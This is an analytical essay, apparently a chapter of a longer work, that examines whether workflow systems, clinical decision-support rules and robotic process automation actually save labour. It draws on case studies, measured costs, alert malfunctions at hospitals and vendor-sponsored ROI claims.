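Bowers, Button and Sharrock (1995), in *Workflow From Within and Without*, observed three sites of a British printing company with over 2,000 employees, two in the north of England and one in London. The company had taken over the printing for a government organisation. The contract required the company to record shop-floor work as it happened, and the customer inspected the reports at monthly meetings. The company used a system that the researchers call PF2.

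An administrator had to register each job with its customer, cost code, deadline and sequence of processes, such as copying and binding. When operators started a process, they used a keypad to identify themselves and enter the job number. When they finished, they identified themselves and the job again and entered the materials they had used and wasted.

PF2 could record a job only if somebody had registered it first, but operators often started urgent or regular jobs before the order form arrived, to keep the machines busy and meet deadlines. PF2 also let each operator log only one process at a time. A skilled operator would set a digital copier to print a long job and scan the next few jobs in the meantime, but could not log the scanning while the copying was still open. The company particularly wanted to bill for scanning, because it took a lot of labour.

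Shared work also caused trouble because PF2 assigned each process to one person. If three people worked on a large job, they had to agree on whose name to enter, and the other two might appear idle. An operator who took over during a colleague's lunch break had to log the work under the colleague's name.

Registering a job with unusual materials and some waste could take several minutes, and an operator might complete tens of jobs a day. A job of two copies took about as long to record as a job of 20,000. Bowers and colleagues did not measure the total time spent registering jobs, but if each took two minutes on average, an operator with 20 jobs would spend 40 minutes a day on it, a twelfth of an eight-hour shift.

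Staff at the London site tried to cope by using PF2's own features. One let operators enter the materials for a group of jobs as a single total, which PF2 divided equally among them. A job of two copies could get the same share as a job of 200, and a job printed entirely on white paper could appear to have used 0.09 sheets of blue. Another feature let operators log a second process after finishing it, as long as they had noted when it began. The staff still worked overtime every week. In six months they cleared their in-trays during the working day only once, after PF2 had been down for three days.

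The northern sites stopped using the keypads. Operators wrote the details on the paper docket that travelled with each job, and one administrative worker typed everything into PF2 at the end of the day or the next morning. This let the printers work as before, but managers could no longer use PF2 to see what was happening on the shop floor, which was one reason for choosing it.

The three days without PF2 are the closest the study comes to comparing work with and without the system, but they are weak evidence, since a quiet few days could also have emptied the in-trays. PF2's main purpose was to show the customer what it was paying for, so it is not a case of labour-saving automation that failed. Bowers and colleagues accept that such a system might be reasonable if the printer includes the extra work in its bid. The company seems to have won the contract without doing so, and its staff did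 the extra work in overtime.

### Who does the work and who benefits

The printers did the typing for reports that went to the customer. Grudin (1988), in *Why CSCW Applications Fail*, had already argued that software for computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW) tends to fail when the people who do the extra work are not the ones who benefit. His main example is a program that finds a time for a meeting by checking everyone's electronic calendar. The manager who calls the meeting benefits, but the staff have to keep calendars that they would not otherwise use. If they don't, they appear to be always free, and the program books meetings they can't attend.

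Such a tool can fail even when it would save labour overall. Suppose each of a manager's ten staff spends five minutes a week updating a calendar, and the manager saves two hours. The group gains 70 minutes a week, but each of the staff has a reason to stop. Once a few do, the manager's saving disappears. Grudin thinks companies keep paying for such products because the managers who approve them have good intuitions only about what would help people like themselves.

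He also passes on a report of a project management system that staff sabotaged. An employee who reported a problem began to receive automatic requests for progress reports, which would go to the chief executive. Staff stopped reporting problems, and the system alerted an administrator that they were no longer using it. Staff then wrote programs that periodically opened files and changed the dates. The company eventually withdrew the system.

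Shared calendars later succeeded at two large companies, Microsoft and Sun Microsystems. In *Discretionary Adoption of Group Support Software*, Palen and Grudin studied both companies in 1994 and 1995 through 17 interviews and a survey sent to about 3,000 people at each. They estimate that at least 75% of employees used the calendars, although senior management had not ordered them to. Ten years earlier, similar engineering companies had largely ignored shared calendars.

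By this time the calendars were useful to the people who had to keep them up to date. At Microsoft, 93% of developers considered automatic reminders important, compared with 60% of administrative assistants. The calendar was also the only way to book a conference room there. This supports Grudin's argument, since he had recommended giving every user a direct benefit. But the networks had improved too, and at least half the respondents at each company felt some pressure from colleagues to use the calendar, so we can't tell how much the reminders contributed. The companies had also developed the calendars themselves, and the researchers chose these companies because they had heard that use was widespread.

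The survey also shows that people put little work into access rules. By default, Microsoft's calendar showed colleagues only when someone was free or busy, while Sun's let everyone on the network read the full entries. Although these defaults were nearly opposite, only about a fifth of users at each company changed them. Keeping the default took no time, but at Sun it meant that users had to remember to lock private entries, such as medical appointments.

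In Grinter's study, software developers at two companies made good use of a workflow-like tool that controlled who could change which piece of code, and when. It sometimes got in their way, for instance by preventing them from working on code until someone had logged a problem to attach the change to. At one of the companies, the developers had built the tool themselves. When its problem-reporting part proved awkward, their managers let them solve the problem by switching from the "developer" role to the "supervisor" role, which had broader permissions. Users of AI agents can also respond to awkward restrictions by broadening permissions. The print workers had no such option, because the contract tied their managers to the system. Grinter suggests that the developers' freedom to negotiate may have mattered more than the software's flexibility.

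### Minutes saved per case

Workplace observation studies seldom report the hours spent on setup and upkeep, which would have to be subtracted from the time saved. In *The effectiveness of workflow management systems*, Reijers, Vanderfeesten and van der Aalst (2016) measured working time and, unlike vendors that commission studies of their own returns, had no product to sell. Between 2001 and 2012, they followed ten Dutch organisations that planned to put a total of 25 processes on workflow systems.

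Only seven of the 25 processes ended up running fully on such a system. Five organisations finished none of theirs. One of them stopped after a larger project had gone far over budget, and the others stopped after a change of management or owner. Disappointing performance was not the main reason, which resembles what Gill found for expert systems. For the seven processes that did go into use, the average working time per case was as follows:

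| Process | Minutes before | Minutes after |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices, public works department | 17.8 | 14.4 |
| Invoices, municipality | 19.6 | 24.2 |
| Changes to staff records | 22.9 | 5.7 |
| Sick leave | 14.0 | 7.2 |
| Appeals, municipality | 24.5 | 12.6 |
| Disability insurance applications | 59.9 | 45.5 |
| Life insurance applications | 35.0 | 29.5 |

The time fell in six of the seven, but the figure for appeals is unreliable. Staff often did the work outside the system and used it only to sign off afterwards, much as the northern print sites did. Others left the program open, so it kept counting time when nobody was working.

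The large saving on staff records also needs to be read with caution. Before the change, departments filled in a paper form and the personnel office copied it into the computer. Afterwards the departments typed in the data themselves, which removed some duplicate work but also shifted some work to them. If the 5.7 minutes leave out this typing, they overstate the saving. The new process also added a check by a personnel manager, who treated it as a low priority and looked at the queue only now and then. The average time per case rose from 9 days to 17.

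At the municipality where invoices took longer, the system let staff send an invoice along almost any path. Of 3,979 invoices, 1,000 followed the same path and the other 2,979 followed 553 different ones. If a designer wrote a rule for each of those 553 paths, each rule would cover about five invoices on average.

The public works department handled about 20,000 invoices a year, so saving 3.3 minutes on each comes to about 1,100 hours. Reijers and colleagues also used simulations to adjust for changes in staffing and caseload, which raised the saving to 5 minutes an invoice, or about 1,670 hours a year. They did not measure the hours spent building and maintaining the system. If those came to 1,250 a year, as in the invented office used earlier, the department would lose about 150 hours a year on the unadjusted figure and gain about 420 on the adjusted one. So even the best measurements of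 time saved are not enough to determine whether this system reduced labour.

### Workflows that office staff build themselves

Some workflow tools let office staff write their own rules in the form "if this happens, do that", which programmers call trigger-action rules. These rules are quick to write but easy to get wrong. For example, the rule "if an order arrives while the manager is away, send it to the deputy" isn't triggered by an order that arrives an hour before the manager leaves, so that order waits until the manager returns. The person who wrote the rule probably meant to cover any order that needs attention during the absence, but it covers only orders that arrive during the absence.

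Two rules that each work correctly can also cause problems when combined. One employee writes a rule that saves every email attachment to the accounts folder. Another writes a rule that emails each new file in that folder to the accounts team. If the first rule also applies to the team's mailbox, the two rules will save and email the same invoice indefinitely. Testing each rule separately would not reveal the loop. XCON's maintainers had the same difficulty, but here the two employees may not know about each other's rules.

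People now build much longer workflows in the same way, often with a language model as one of the steps. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) analysed 6,003 public templates that included a language model. The templates were for n8n, a platform on which users connect applications by arranging blocks on a screen. They had about 17 working components on average, and only 23% ran in a straight line from start to finish. Most of the others branched, repeated steps or had several separate parts.

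One template reads invoices that staff upload to Slack, an office messaging service. It converts the image to text and uses a language model to extract the vendor and the amounts. Further steps repair the model's output, check for duplicates, compare the invoice with a database and determine the next action. If the result is ambiguous, the workflow sends it to a person. The language model replaces the rules for reading an invoice, but somebody still had to write the rules for the later steps.

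The researchers detected error handling in about 30% of the templates (1,829) and could link it to the language model's output in only 11% of all templates (684). Most of it consisted of simple settings on a single block, such as retrying or continuing after a failure. Retrying helps when a service is briefly unavailable, but not when the language model returns the wrong amount, because the platform counts that step as a success.

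Human approval was even rarer, appearing in 167 templates (under 3%). In 27% of the templates, the model's output could reach an outside service, such as email or a database, with no check in between. Adding approval also takes some configuration. In one template, the author had to provide for requests by Slack and email, and for three outcomes: the reviewer approves, refuses or does not answer in time.

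These figures probably make working practice look more careless than it is. Many public templates are tutorials or demonstrations, and a company might add checks before relying on one. Tang and colleagues also counted approval only where a template contained an explicit approval step or wording such as "wait for approval", so they would have missed a workflow whose author reads every draft before sending it. The files also don't record how often anyone ran or repaired a workflow, so they can't show whether leaving out error handling saved its author time or made more work for a colleague.

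## Business-rules engines: cost records and failure reports

Workflow tools usually attach the conditions for a decision to the steps that use them, whereas a business-rules engine stores them separately. When a program needs a decision, it sends the facts of the case to the engine and acts on the answer. Hospitals use similar rules, called *clinical decision support*, to warn doctors about risky prescriptions or overdue tests. These rules usually run inside the patient-record software rather than in a separate commercial engine, but they work in much the same way. Hospitals have published what some of them cost and how they failed.

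### How an engine reaches a decision

Many engines store rules as a decision table, in which each row is a rule. This invented table limits the dose of a drug that the kidneys remove from the body:

| Kidney function (ml per minute) | Daily dose ordered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30 | Above 300 mg | Warn that the limit is 300 mg |
| 30 to 59 | Above 600 mg | Warn that the limit is 600 mg |
| 60 or more | Above 1,200 mg | Warn that the limit is 1,200 mg |

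If a doctor orders 900 mg for a patient whose kidney function is 45, the engine checks each row, finds that only the middle one matches, and displays its warning. A result of 59.5 falls between two rows, so the patient gets no warning at any dose. If the author had written "30 to 60", a patient at exactly 60 with an order for 1,500 mg would match two rows, and the author would have to specify which one applies. Software can find such gaps and overlaps automatically, but a pharmacist or doctor has to check whether 300 mg is the right limit.

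Other engines use separate if-then rules. A Toptal tutorial describes Drools, an open-source engine that holds facts in a working memory, as XCON did. In *Rules Engine*, the software developer Martin Fowler warns that chaining, in which one rule changes a fact that another depends on, can become very hard to reason about and debug.

Keeping rules separate from the code also lets an organisation store every version of them, with the date, author and reason for each change. If someone disputes a decision, staff can look up the rules that applied when it was made. Before releasing a new version, they can run old cases with known answers through it and see which answers change.

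### One change, from request to live use

Suppose a hospital decides to lower the 600 mg limit to 500 mg. Editing the table takes a minute, but other people also have to work on the change. The steps below combine three sources. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) recommended tests after rules had failed at the same hospital. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes the follow-up report, a practice for new alerts at the Mayo Clinic.

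| Step | Who spends time on it |
|---|---|
| Request | The department that wants the change, and a clinical lead who reviews it |
| Approval | A committee of clinicians, and sometimes a second committee |
| Editing | An analyst, who changes the rule and records the reason |
| Testing | A second analyst, who tests this rule and checks that the others still work |
| Silent running | Staff who check, for up to a month, when the warning would have appeared |
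| Release | IT staff, who move the rule into the live system and test it again |
| Follow-up | Whoever asked for the rule, who reports on its value within three months |

Much of the delay comes from waiting for committees. A committee at Brigham may not meet for another month, and may then refer the question to a different group. One staff member told Khan and Schnipper that comparing the hospital's alerts with an updated policy on contrast dye had taken months. The working hours are also easy to underestimate. The edit took one minute, but if a committee of 12 discusses the new dose limit for ten minutes, that discussion alone takes two hours of labour.

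Releasing rule changes can also be laborious. *Stop your business rules engines* (Ad Hoc, 2017) reports that safely updating the engine's rules at HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance site, required downtime and a file of several gigabytes. Ad Hoc is a contractor that later built part of the site with ordinary code, so it has an interest in how the two approaches compare. It concedes that one could blame the particular installation rather than rules engines in general.

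### Whether business staff maintained the rules

Advocates of rules engines promised that business staff would make changes themselves. BRCommunity's *Self-service Rule Maintenance for the Real World* argues that this is cheaper and faster, because business staff understand why a rule should change, whereas programmers need an explanation and may be busy until the next quarter. Fowler thinks the idea sounds plausible but rarely works out, though he says the few cases he has seen are not a valid sample. He also warned that a simple rule change can have many unintended consequences. An advocate of rules products replied on SmartData Collective that their own experience was the opposite. Neither gives any counts.

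Independent evidence is scarce. *Development and Evaluation of a Metadata-Driven Rule Repository and Daily Screening System* describes the closest case, a Korean hospital that checks its diagnosis codes against payment rules every day. The medical records staff update the criteria and refine the rules as needed, and can make most changes without anyone rebuilding the software. IT staff still maintain the database. The original developer has not yet handed the system over to another developer, although a colleague used it for the evaluation and corrected several errors along the way. This is the hospital's own account, but it makes a limited version of the promise credible, in which staff adjust criteria within a structure that a developer built.

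Engines rely on other programs to send them facts, which helps explain the limit. A pharmacist can lower a dose in the table above without help. But if the new dose limit depends on the patient's weight, and the program does not yet send the weight to the engine, a programmer has to add it. At Brigham, clinicians can't edit the alerts they receive, so they submit requests. One clinical lead complained to Khan and Schnipper that the person who asked for an alert isn't there when the designers try to work out what it is for. The pathologists who used ripple-down rules had much more control, but their software was designed to confine the effects of each new rule.

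### What a set of dosing rules cost

*Costs Associated with Developing and Implementing a Computerized Clinical Decision Support System* (Field, Rochon and colleagues, 2008) records the hours a team spent adding dosing advice for patients with poor kidney function to a commercial record system in long-term care. The team took 924.5 hours to build 94 alerts for 62 drugs, or nearly ten hours per alert. At average US wages, this came to $48,668.57.

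Preparing the medical content took 482 hours, over half the total. Physicians contributed 414 hours, more than any other group. Field and colleagues estimate that the project would have cost about $34,200 if a reliable database of kidney dosing had already existed, and about $23,700 if the team could have used an existing add-on. So gathering the medical knowledge was a large part of the expense, as gathering knowledge had been for expert systems.

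Khan and Schnipper put annual upkeep at 10–20% of the cost of creation, citing a study that is apparently this one, since the number of alerts and the costs match. Applied to the hours spent on creation, that is 92 to 185 hours a year, or one to two per alert. Such a round range looks more like a planning assumption than a count. An interviewee in Healthcare IT News' *How NCH Healthcare reduced alert burden with more meaningful CDS* says, without giving a source, that upkeep of an average hospital's custom rules takes 60 hours a month, and at least double that if staff look for problems instead of waiting for complaints. Donovan, Abell and colleagues (2023) note in *Implementation costs of hospital-based computerised decision support systems* that researchers lack guidance on how to calculate the cost of introducing such systems, so better figures may be slow to arrive.

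Language models might reduce the work of writing rules. Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*, asked several models to write rules for sorting COVID-19 patients by risk, then compared these with rules written by experienced clinicians, using 3,277 assessments of 109 patients. Once the prompts listed the variables to use, average agreement ranged from 32% to 82%, depending on the model and the prompt. Even at 82%, the two sets of rules would disagree on about 600 assessments, and a clinician would have to work out which rules were responsible.

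The models in that study ranged from GPT-3.5 to Grok-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet, and current models would probably do better. Sivasothy and colleagues expect such drafts to save clinicians some rounds of revision, but they did not measure how long clinicians took. They could measure agreement only because clinicians had already written a complete set of rules. A hospital without one would have to check the draft another way.

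### Costs against measured benefits

Some of the same researchers later measured how much money kidney-dosing alerts saved in a large long-term care facility, apparently with the same system. *Immediate financial impact of computerized clinical decision support for long-term care residents* (Subramanian, Hoover and colleagues, 2012) reports a randomised trial in which only some units received the alerts. The trial compared the cost of the orders that triggered alerts with the cost of the orders that prescribers finally submitted. Spending fell slightly on drugs and rose on laboratory tests, for a net saving of $1,391.43, or 7.6%.

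That is less than 3% of what the rules cost to build. If residents stayed on most drugs for 180 days instead of the 30 the researchers assumed, the saving could reach $7,998, about a sixth of the building cost. Annual upkeep at 10% of the building cost would be about $4,900. The trial covers only the units with alerts, so using alerts throughout the facility would have saved more. Selling the same rules to many facilities would spread the building cost. But on these figures, one facility could not expect to recover its money from cheaper prescriptions. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the main reason for such a system has to be safer, better prescribing, which they did not price.

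A smaller trial gave a similar result. *Implementation of clinical decision support in young children with acute gastroenteritis* reports one-off costs of €7,000 for a system in an emergency department. Average costs were €346 per child with the system and €350 without it, a difference that could easily be chance, and the children's stays were no shorter. If the €4 saving were real, the hospital would need to treat 1,750 children to recover the €7,000, not counting upkeep.

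Reviews that include health benefits are more favourable. In *Digital Health Technology Interventions for Improving Medication Safety*, most economic evaluations of computerised prescribing and decision support found it cost-effective, meaning that the health gained was worth the price, but only three of 13 found that it saved money. *Making Healthcare Safer IV* concludes with moderate certainty that decision support reduces medication errors, and with low certainty that it reduces harm from drugs. The net benefit was hard to estimate because studies generally measured either the benefits or the harms. These results give hospitals a reason to use such rules but don't show that the rules save labour.

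### Rules that stopped working

Wright and colleagues investigated four failures at Brigham, where they had access to the source code, the logs and the developers. They estimated how many alerts would have appeared on each day of a failure by fitting a trend, adjusted for weekends, to the normal days before and after it.

| Alert | What went wrong | Duration | Expected alerts | Actual alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
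| Thyroid test for patients on the heart drug amiodarone | Someone changed the drug's internal code but not the rule | Over three years | 33,293 | 23,519 |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two conditions, apparently by accident | 850 days | About 177,000 more than appeared | Almost none |
| All reminders | A software upgrade changed how the program processed them | A few days | 380,835 | 1,240,017 |
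| Drugs to prevent blood clots in heart patients | An outside drug database failed after a restart | 19 days | 24,751 | 94,343 |

The amiodarone alert failed gradually. Patients who already took the drug kept its old code, 40, and their doctors still saw the alert. New patients got the code 7099, which the rule did not include. Since the alert applied only after a year of treatment, the number of alerts did not change at first and then slowly fell. A researcher discovered the problem by chance while demonstrating the software in February 2013, and staff fixed it the next day.

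The team then plotted the daily counts for all 201 active alerts and noticed a problem with the lead-test alert. Somebody had added conditions for the patient's sex and smoking status without entering any values to match, so the rule never applied to any two-year-old. The official change log had no entry for this rule since 2006 and an automatic log was faulty, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find the cause. They suspect that an analyst had opened the wrong rule, and nobody was routinely testing the rules that were supposed to stay the same.

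Users quickly noticed the other two failures, which produced too many alerts. After the upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy showed reminders for mammograms and cholesterol tests. The counts overstate the number of patients affected because the same alert can appear several times for one patient.

None of the four failures began with a deliberate change to the rule involved, so the work of catching them should be counted as testing and review when calculating net labour saved. If nobody does this work, the calculation counts the skipped hours as a saving.

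To see whether other hospitals had such problems, Wright and colleagues surveyed chief medical information officers, the physicians responsible for a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 had them at least once a year. Software upgrades and changes to codes were the most common causes, with 18 mentions each. Users' reports had revealed malfunctions at 24 of the hospitals, while system testing had found them at only nine. None of the officers was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users.

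The sample was small and not representative, and officers who had seen malfunctions were probably more likely to answer. But users seldom report an alert that fails to appear, so the officers may have missed many such failures. In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018) later found similar patterns across organisations and record systems, including more trouble with codes and upgrades.

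Brigham has since moved to a commercial record system, and maintaining the rules is still difficult. Its information systems team meets monthly to review alerts that clinicians almost never accept, usually 1% of the time or less. According to Khan and Schnipper, these reviews lead the hospital to discontinue zero to two of its thousands of alerts each month. At two a month, retiring 2,000 alerts would take over 80 years. Committees often resist retiring alerts they recommended, and a member of the team admitted to having "slacked a bit" on maintenance for lack of time. Even if churn at Brigham is much lower than it was for XCON, its rules don't necessarily need less upkeep, since staff may be leaving the work undone.

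A rule can also go wrong without any technical fault. In April 2023, clinicians at the Mayo Clinic began overriding far more alerts about patients whose isolation precautions did not match their infection. Al Wahsh and colleagues found no error in the alert's logic. The clinic had ended universal masking around that time, and the alert was interrupting bedside nurses who considered this kind of surveillance outside their job. The team had to interview staff to discover this, and recommended showing the alert only to infection-control administrators.

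The Mayo review also shows how to limit the work. Of about 1,500 interruptive alerts, 11 accounted for nearly half of all overrides, so an existing panel of over 30 experts could discuss those 11 in a single session. If that session lasted an hour, it took about 30 hours of staff time, or under three hours per alert.

### Poor rules and habit

Clinicians override most alerts, but override rates don't measure how often they ignore a warning. At Mayo, the rate was about 95% for the 11 most overridden alerts and 75% for the rest. Khan and Schnipper cite rates as high as 96% in earlier research. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined 1,243 appearances of a blood-pressure alert, of which clinicians overrode 742. In 650 of those cases, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These are sensible responses to a warning, though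 some clinicians may not have followed through.

One explanation for high override rates is that the rules are poor. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) found that many of the override reasons were that the alert was inaccurate. Mayo's most overridden alert asks doctors to verify the medicines a patient took before admission, and they took no action on 99% of its 303,166 appearances. The experts explained that it appears whenever a doctor opens the medication list before the pharmacist has finished. They blamed design or overlapping work for four of the eight alerts with stable, high override counts, and legal or accreditation requirements for the other four, problems that doctors and nurses can't fix by reading more carefully.

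Another explanation is habit. *Alert override as a habitual behavior* (2017) argues that clinicians who get too many alerts come to close them automatically, without deciding whether they are relevant. If so, an override is weak evidence about the quality of the rule. The stated reasons also become less reliable, since people can choose a reason from a list out of habit.

Expert review of individual overrides can partly separate the effect of poor rules from that of habit. Healthcare Dive reports on a three-year study of medication alerts at a teaching hospital with nearly 800 beds. Clinicians overrode almost three quarters of the alerts, and the researchers judged 40% of the overrides inappropriate. Out of every 100 alerts, clinicians therefore accepted about 25, rightly overrode about 45 and wrongly overrode about 30. The 45 appropriate overrides are evidence of poor rules. The 30 inappropriate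 ones could come from habit, haste or honest misjudgement, so habit explains at most about 30 overrides of good alerts.

Most overrides of duplicate-drug and allergy alerts were appropriate, but most overrides of advice based on kidney function were not. Alerts from rules like those Field's team built may therefore have been worth reading more often than clinicians' responses suggest.

Poor rules probably also help create the habit of overriding alerts. The clinicians at Brigham said they lost trust after many false alarms and then overrode most alerts, including good ones. Only 15 of about 444 clinicians Khan and Schnipper contacted took part, so people with strong complaints may be overrepresented. But Khan and Schnipper also cite evidence that clinicians accepted more of the serious and moderate drug-interaction alerts when the software ranked alerts by severity, which suggests that better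 rules can weaken the habit.

Clinicians spend little time closing alerts. Khan and Schnipper cite a large health system where about 53,000 interruptive alerts a month took up 71 hours, or under five seconds each. The more serious problem is that clinicians may miss a warning they should have read, which the total hours don't measure.

### Banks, insurers and benefit offices

The same causes of failure should apply in other fields. A bank's rules also depend on product codes, software upgrades and outside databases, and an analyst at an insurer can just as easily open the wrong rule. The HealthCare.gov account suggests that releasing rules can be awkward in public benefits too, although it covers only one installation.

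Authoring costs in Field's project are a weaker guide to those of business-rules engines. Physicians accounted for 45% of the project's hours, and much of the work was establishing safe doses. A benefits office can take many of its rules from legislation, which should reduce the work of deciding what the rules are. However, lawyers may have to interpret the text, and a new law can require many changes by a fixed date.

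The weak financial returns in hospitals are a poor guide to other industries. A hospital alert replaces hardly any labour, because a doctor still has to treat the patient. A bank's engine can approve a loan without anyone reading the application, and at high volume the labour saved could be worth far more than the rules cost. There is little published evidence on how often this happens, apart from studies that vendors paid for. Override rates are relevant only where the engine refers cases to staff, for example when someone has to clear a payment it flagged as possible fraud.

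Silent failures may be easier to find in a bank, where staff reconcile accounts, than in a benefits office. Applicants wrongly refused benefits may assume the decision was correct, and people who receive too much have little reason to complain.

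## Robotic process automation: savings reported by companies and vendors

An RPA bot uses the same screens as a clerk, so unlike a business-rules engine, it doesn't need other programs to send it facts. This makes bots quick to build, but they can stop working when a screen changes.

### How a bot works and why it breaks

Suppose a phone company wants a bot to replace lost SIM cards. A developer gives the bot a user name and password and lists the steps: log in to the customer system, type the phone number into the box labelled "Account", press Search, open the second tab, enter the new SIM number and press Save. The developer also specifies how to find each box or button, for example by its label, internal name or position on the screen.

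Any of these can fail, and a clerk would hardly notice most of the changes that break them. When the password expires, the bot can't log in. If an update changes the label "Account" to "Customer ID", a bot that searches for the old label finds nothing. If the update adds a message asking the user to confirm the change, the bot may wait for a screen that never appears. A new tab to the left of the others could be worse, because the bot might carry on and type the SIM number into the wrong form.

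Older programs called screen scrapers were even more fragile than RPA bots. Lacity, Willcocks and Craig (2015), in *Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2*, quote a director of the RPA vendor Blue Prism, who recalls that a screen scraper failed if anybody touched the screen while it was running. RPA bots still need upkeep. In *Robotic Process Automation*, the same researchers' 2015 case study of a large European energy supplier, a bot needed reconfiguring when a system it used gained new menu items or buttons.

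This kind of upkeep is a repair, since the bot's task stays the same and only the software around it has changed. A company may also want the bot to do something different. When O2 took advance orders for the iPhone, some excited customers ordered several times, and the bot sent them several phones. Nothing had broken, but O2 had to add "common sense" rules that its clerks had never needed. Automation causes the entire cost of a repair. But a company that changes its refund policy would have had to retrain its clerks anyway, so only the time it takes to change the bot beyond what retraining would have taken should count as a cost of automation.

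Finally, a company may retire a bot. The energy supplier expected a new company-wide system to make its bot for correcting implausible meter readings unnecessary. But the new system still left staff with a lot of manual work, so the supplier used bots for the readings again, presumably after rebuilding them for the new screens.

### Telefónica O2 and two other companies

O2, a British mobile network, had 24 million customers in 2015. By 2009 a contractor in India employed 375 people to do O2's back-office work, and O2 had another 50 in Britain. In 2010 O2 tried using bots to process SIM replacements and add credits to customers' accounts. Blue Prism's consultants set up the bots within two weeks, and the bots worked so fast that O2's fraud and security team searched for an intruder.

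O2's IT department then automated two processes, including SIM replacement, in three weeks with workflow software it already owned. Over three years, O2 expected a net benefit of nearly £1 million from bots and none from the workflow software. Lacity and colleagues attribute the difference to the IT staff that the workflow project needed. The head of the back office could staff the bot project from a process improvement team "with zero effect on the Back Office budget".

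Those people still had to spend time on the bots, which left them less time to improve other processes. If the forecast left that time out, as the quotation suggests, some of the bots' advantage came from counting labour for the alternative but not for the bots.

The work required little labour, however. Two employees took a week's course, worked beside a consultant for about a month and were almost independent after 12 weeks. A third joined later. By early 2015 the three had automated 15 core processes, which covered about 35% of back-office transactions.

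Lacity and colleagues' other cases in the series were the energy supplier and Xchanging, a company that processes insurance policies and claims for others. *Robotic Process Automation at Xchanging* (Willcocks, Lacity and Craig, 2015) describes the Xchanging case. The last row of this table assumes that each employee works 2,000 hours a year.

| | O2 | Energy supplier | Xchanging |
|---|---|---|---|
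| Automated processes | 15 | About 25 | 14 |
| Robots | Over 160 | 300 | 27 |
| Transactions a month | 400,000–500,000 | 1 million | 120,000 |
| Staff who build or run bots | 3 developers | 15–21 | 6, plus technical support |
| Claimed result | 650–800% return in three years | 200% return in one year | Typically 30% off the cost of a process |
| Staff time per transaction | About 4 seconds | 9–13 seconds | 30 seconds |

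At O2, a "robot" meant one Blue Prism licence, so several robots could work on the same process. The staff figures are incomplete. O2's count of three developers leaves out the people who ran its servers or dealt with exceptions. The energy supplier's study emphasizes that only two people controlled 300 robots, but they belonged to a central team of about nine, and three other business units had teams of two to four.

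Even so, upkeep probably used up little of the labour that O2 saved. The contractor in India had about 250 people on the remaining back-office work, and Lacity and colleagues estimate that it would have needed closer to 500 without the bots. The roughly 250 jobs saved work out to five to six minutes per automated transaction, which is believable, since O2 considered a task simple if it took a person under four minutes. O2 also had good data on the old work, because the contractor's system had timed each process for years. Even if the bots took 30 people, ten times the number of developers, O2 would still have saved about 220 jobs.

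The claimed returns are less convincing. O2 reportedly recovered its costs in 12 months. If it had spent all the money at the start and gained the same benefit each year, its three-year return would have been 200%. To reach 650%, the benefits in the second and third years must have averaged more than three times those in the first. That is possible, because O2 expanded from 20 robots to over 160, but it also had to buy more licences. Lacity and colleagues don't break down the costs or give a figure for upkeep. A later journal article, *Robotic Process Automation at Telefonica O2* (Lacity and Willcocks, 2016), reports annual returns of up to 200%. The trade site SSON used 800%, the top of the original range, in its headline.

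The energy supplier's figures can't all be right. A typical project reportedly took 12 months to pay for itself and returned 200% in its first year, but a project that has only just recovered its costs has made no net return. The same study also reports that costs fell by 200%, which is impossible because costs can't fall by more than 100%. The supplier's business cases did at least include RPA staff as well as licences, hardware and IT services. The published paper gives Xchanging's monthly volume as "120,000 cases??", and the question marks suggest that someone meant to check the figure.

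Blue Prism sponsored this research, and the O2 study opens with the results to "convince potential RPA adopters" of their value. The researchers also chose companies where RPA had succeeded. The cases are good evidence that a company with hundreds of thousands of similar transactions a month can save far more labour than its bots need, but they can't show how often smaller companies do so.

### A return built on one interview

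Vendors also pay consultants to estimate what a customer could gain. The research firm Forrester does this by building a "composite organization", an imaginary company based on real customers. Forrester's *The Total Economic Impact Of IBM Robotic Process Automation* (2021) bases its composite on a single interview with a decision-maker at a Brazilian group of credit unions. IBM paid for the study, supplied the customer's name and gave feedback, but Forrester kept editorial control.

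The composite has 100 people opening customer accounts. With bots, it moves 10 of them to other work in the first year, 50 in the second and 80 in the third. Forrester multiplies these numbers by a Brazilian labour cost of $7,410 a year, subtracts 10% for risk and discounts later years. The result is about $737,000. Forrester then adds $255,000 for fraud that bots help prevent, for a total benefit of $992,000.

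The costs come to $442,500, of which $309,000 is for additional software, such as programs that read scanned documents. IBM's licences and services cost $84,000. The remaining $50,000 pays for eight employees who each spend a quarter of their time choosing tasks for the bots, building and maintaining them, and helping users. Forrester doesn't estimate upkeep separately. Dividing the net benefit by the costs gives the advertised return of 124%.

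Forrester's tables make it possible to calculate the return on other assumptions:

| Assumption | Three-year return |
|---|---|
| As published | 124% |
| Twice as much internal labour | 102% |
| Twice as much internal labour and IBM consultancy | 82% |
| Twice as much internal labour, no benefit from fraud prevention | 50% |
| Published costs, but only half the saving on staff is due to bots | 41% |

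Doubling the internal labour makes little difference to the return, because over three years the composite spends only six person-years on its bots and frees 140 person-years of work. Internal labour would have to be about 12 times higher to eliminate the return.

The last row matters more. Opening an account used to take 10 to 12 tasks. The credit unions redesigned the process to take six or seven, of which bots handle three or four. The redesign therefore eliminated more than half of the tasks that staff no longer do, which might have been possible without buying any bots. Forrester says its 10% reduction for risk allows for this, but 10% seems low. If bots account for only half the saving on staff, and the fraud estimate is left out, the composite loses money.

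For the vendor SS&C Blue Prism, Forrester (2024) calculated a return of 330% from five interviews and a survey of 166 people. The composite company is a financial firm with 10,000 employees. Its automation team grows from five people to 31 in three years, as it builds up to 120 bot processes and 14 workflows. The labour saved is worth $12.7 million, less than the total cost of $16.2 million.

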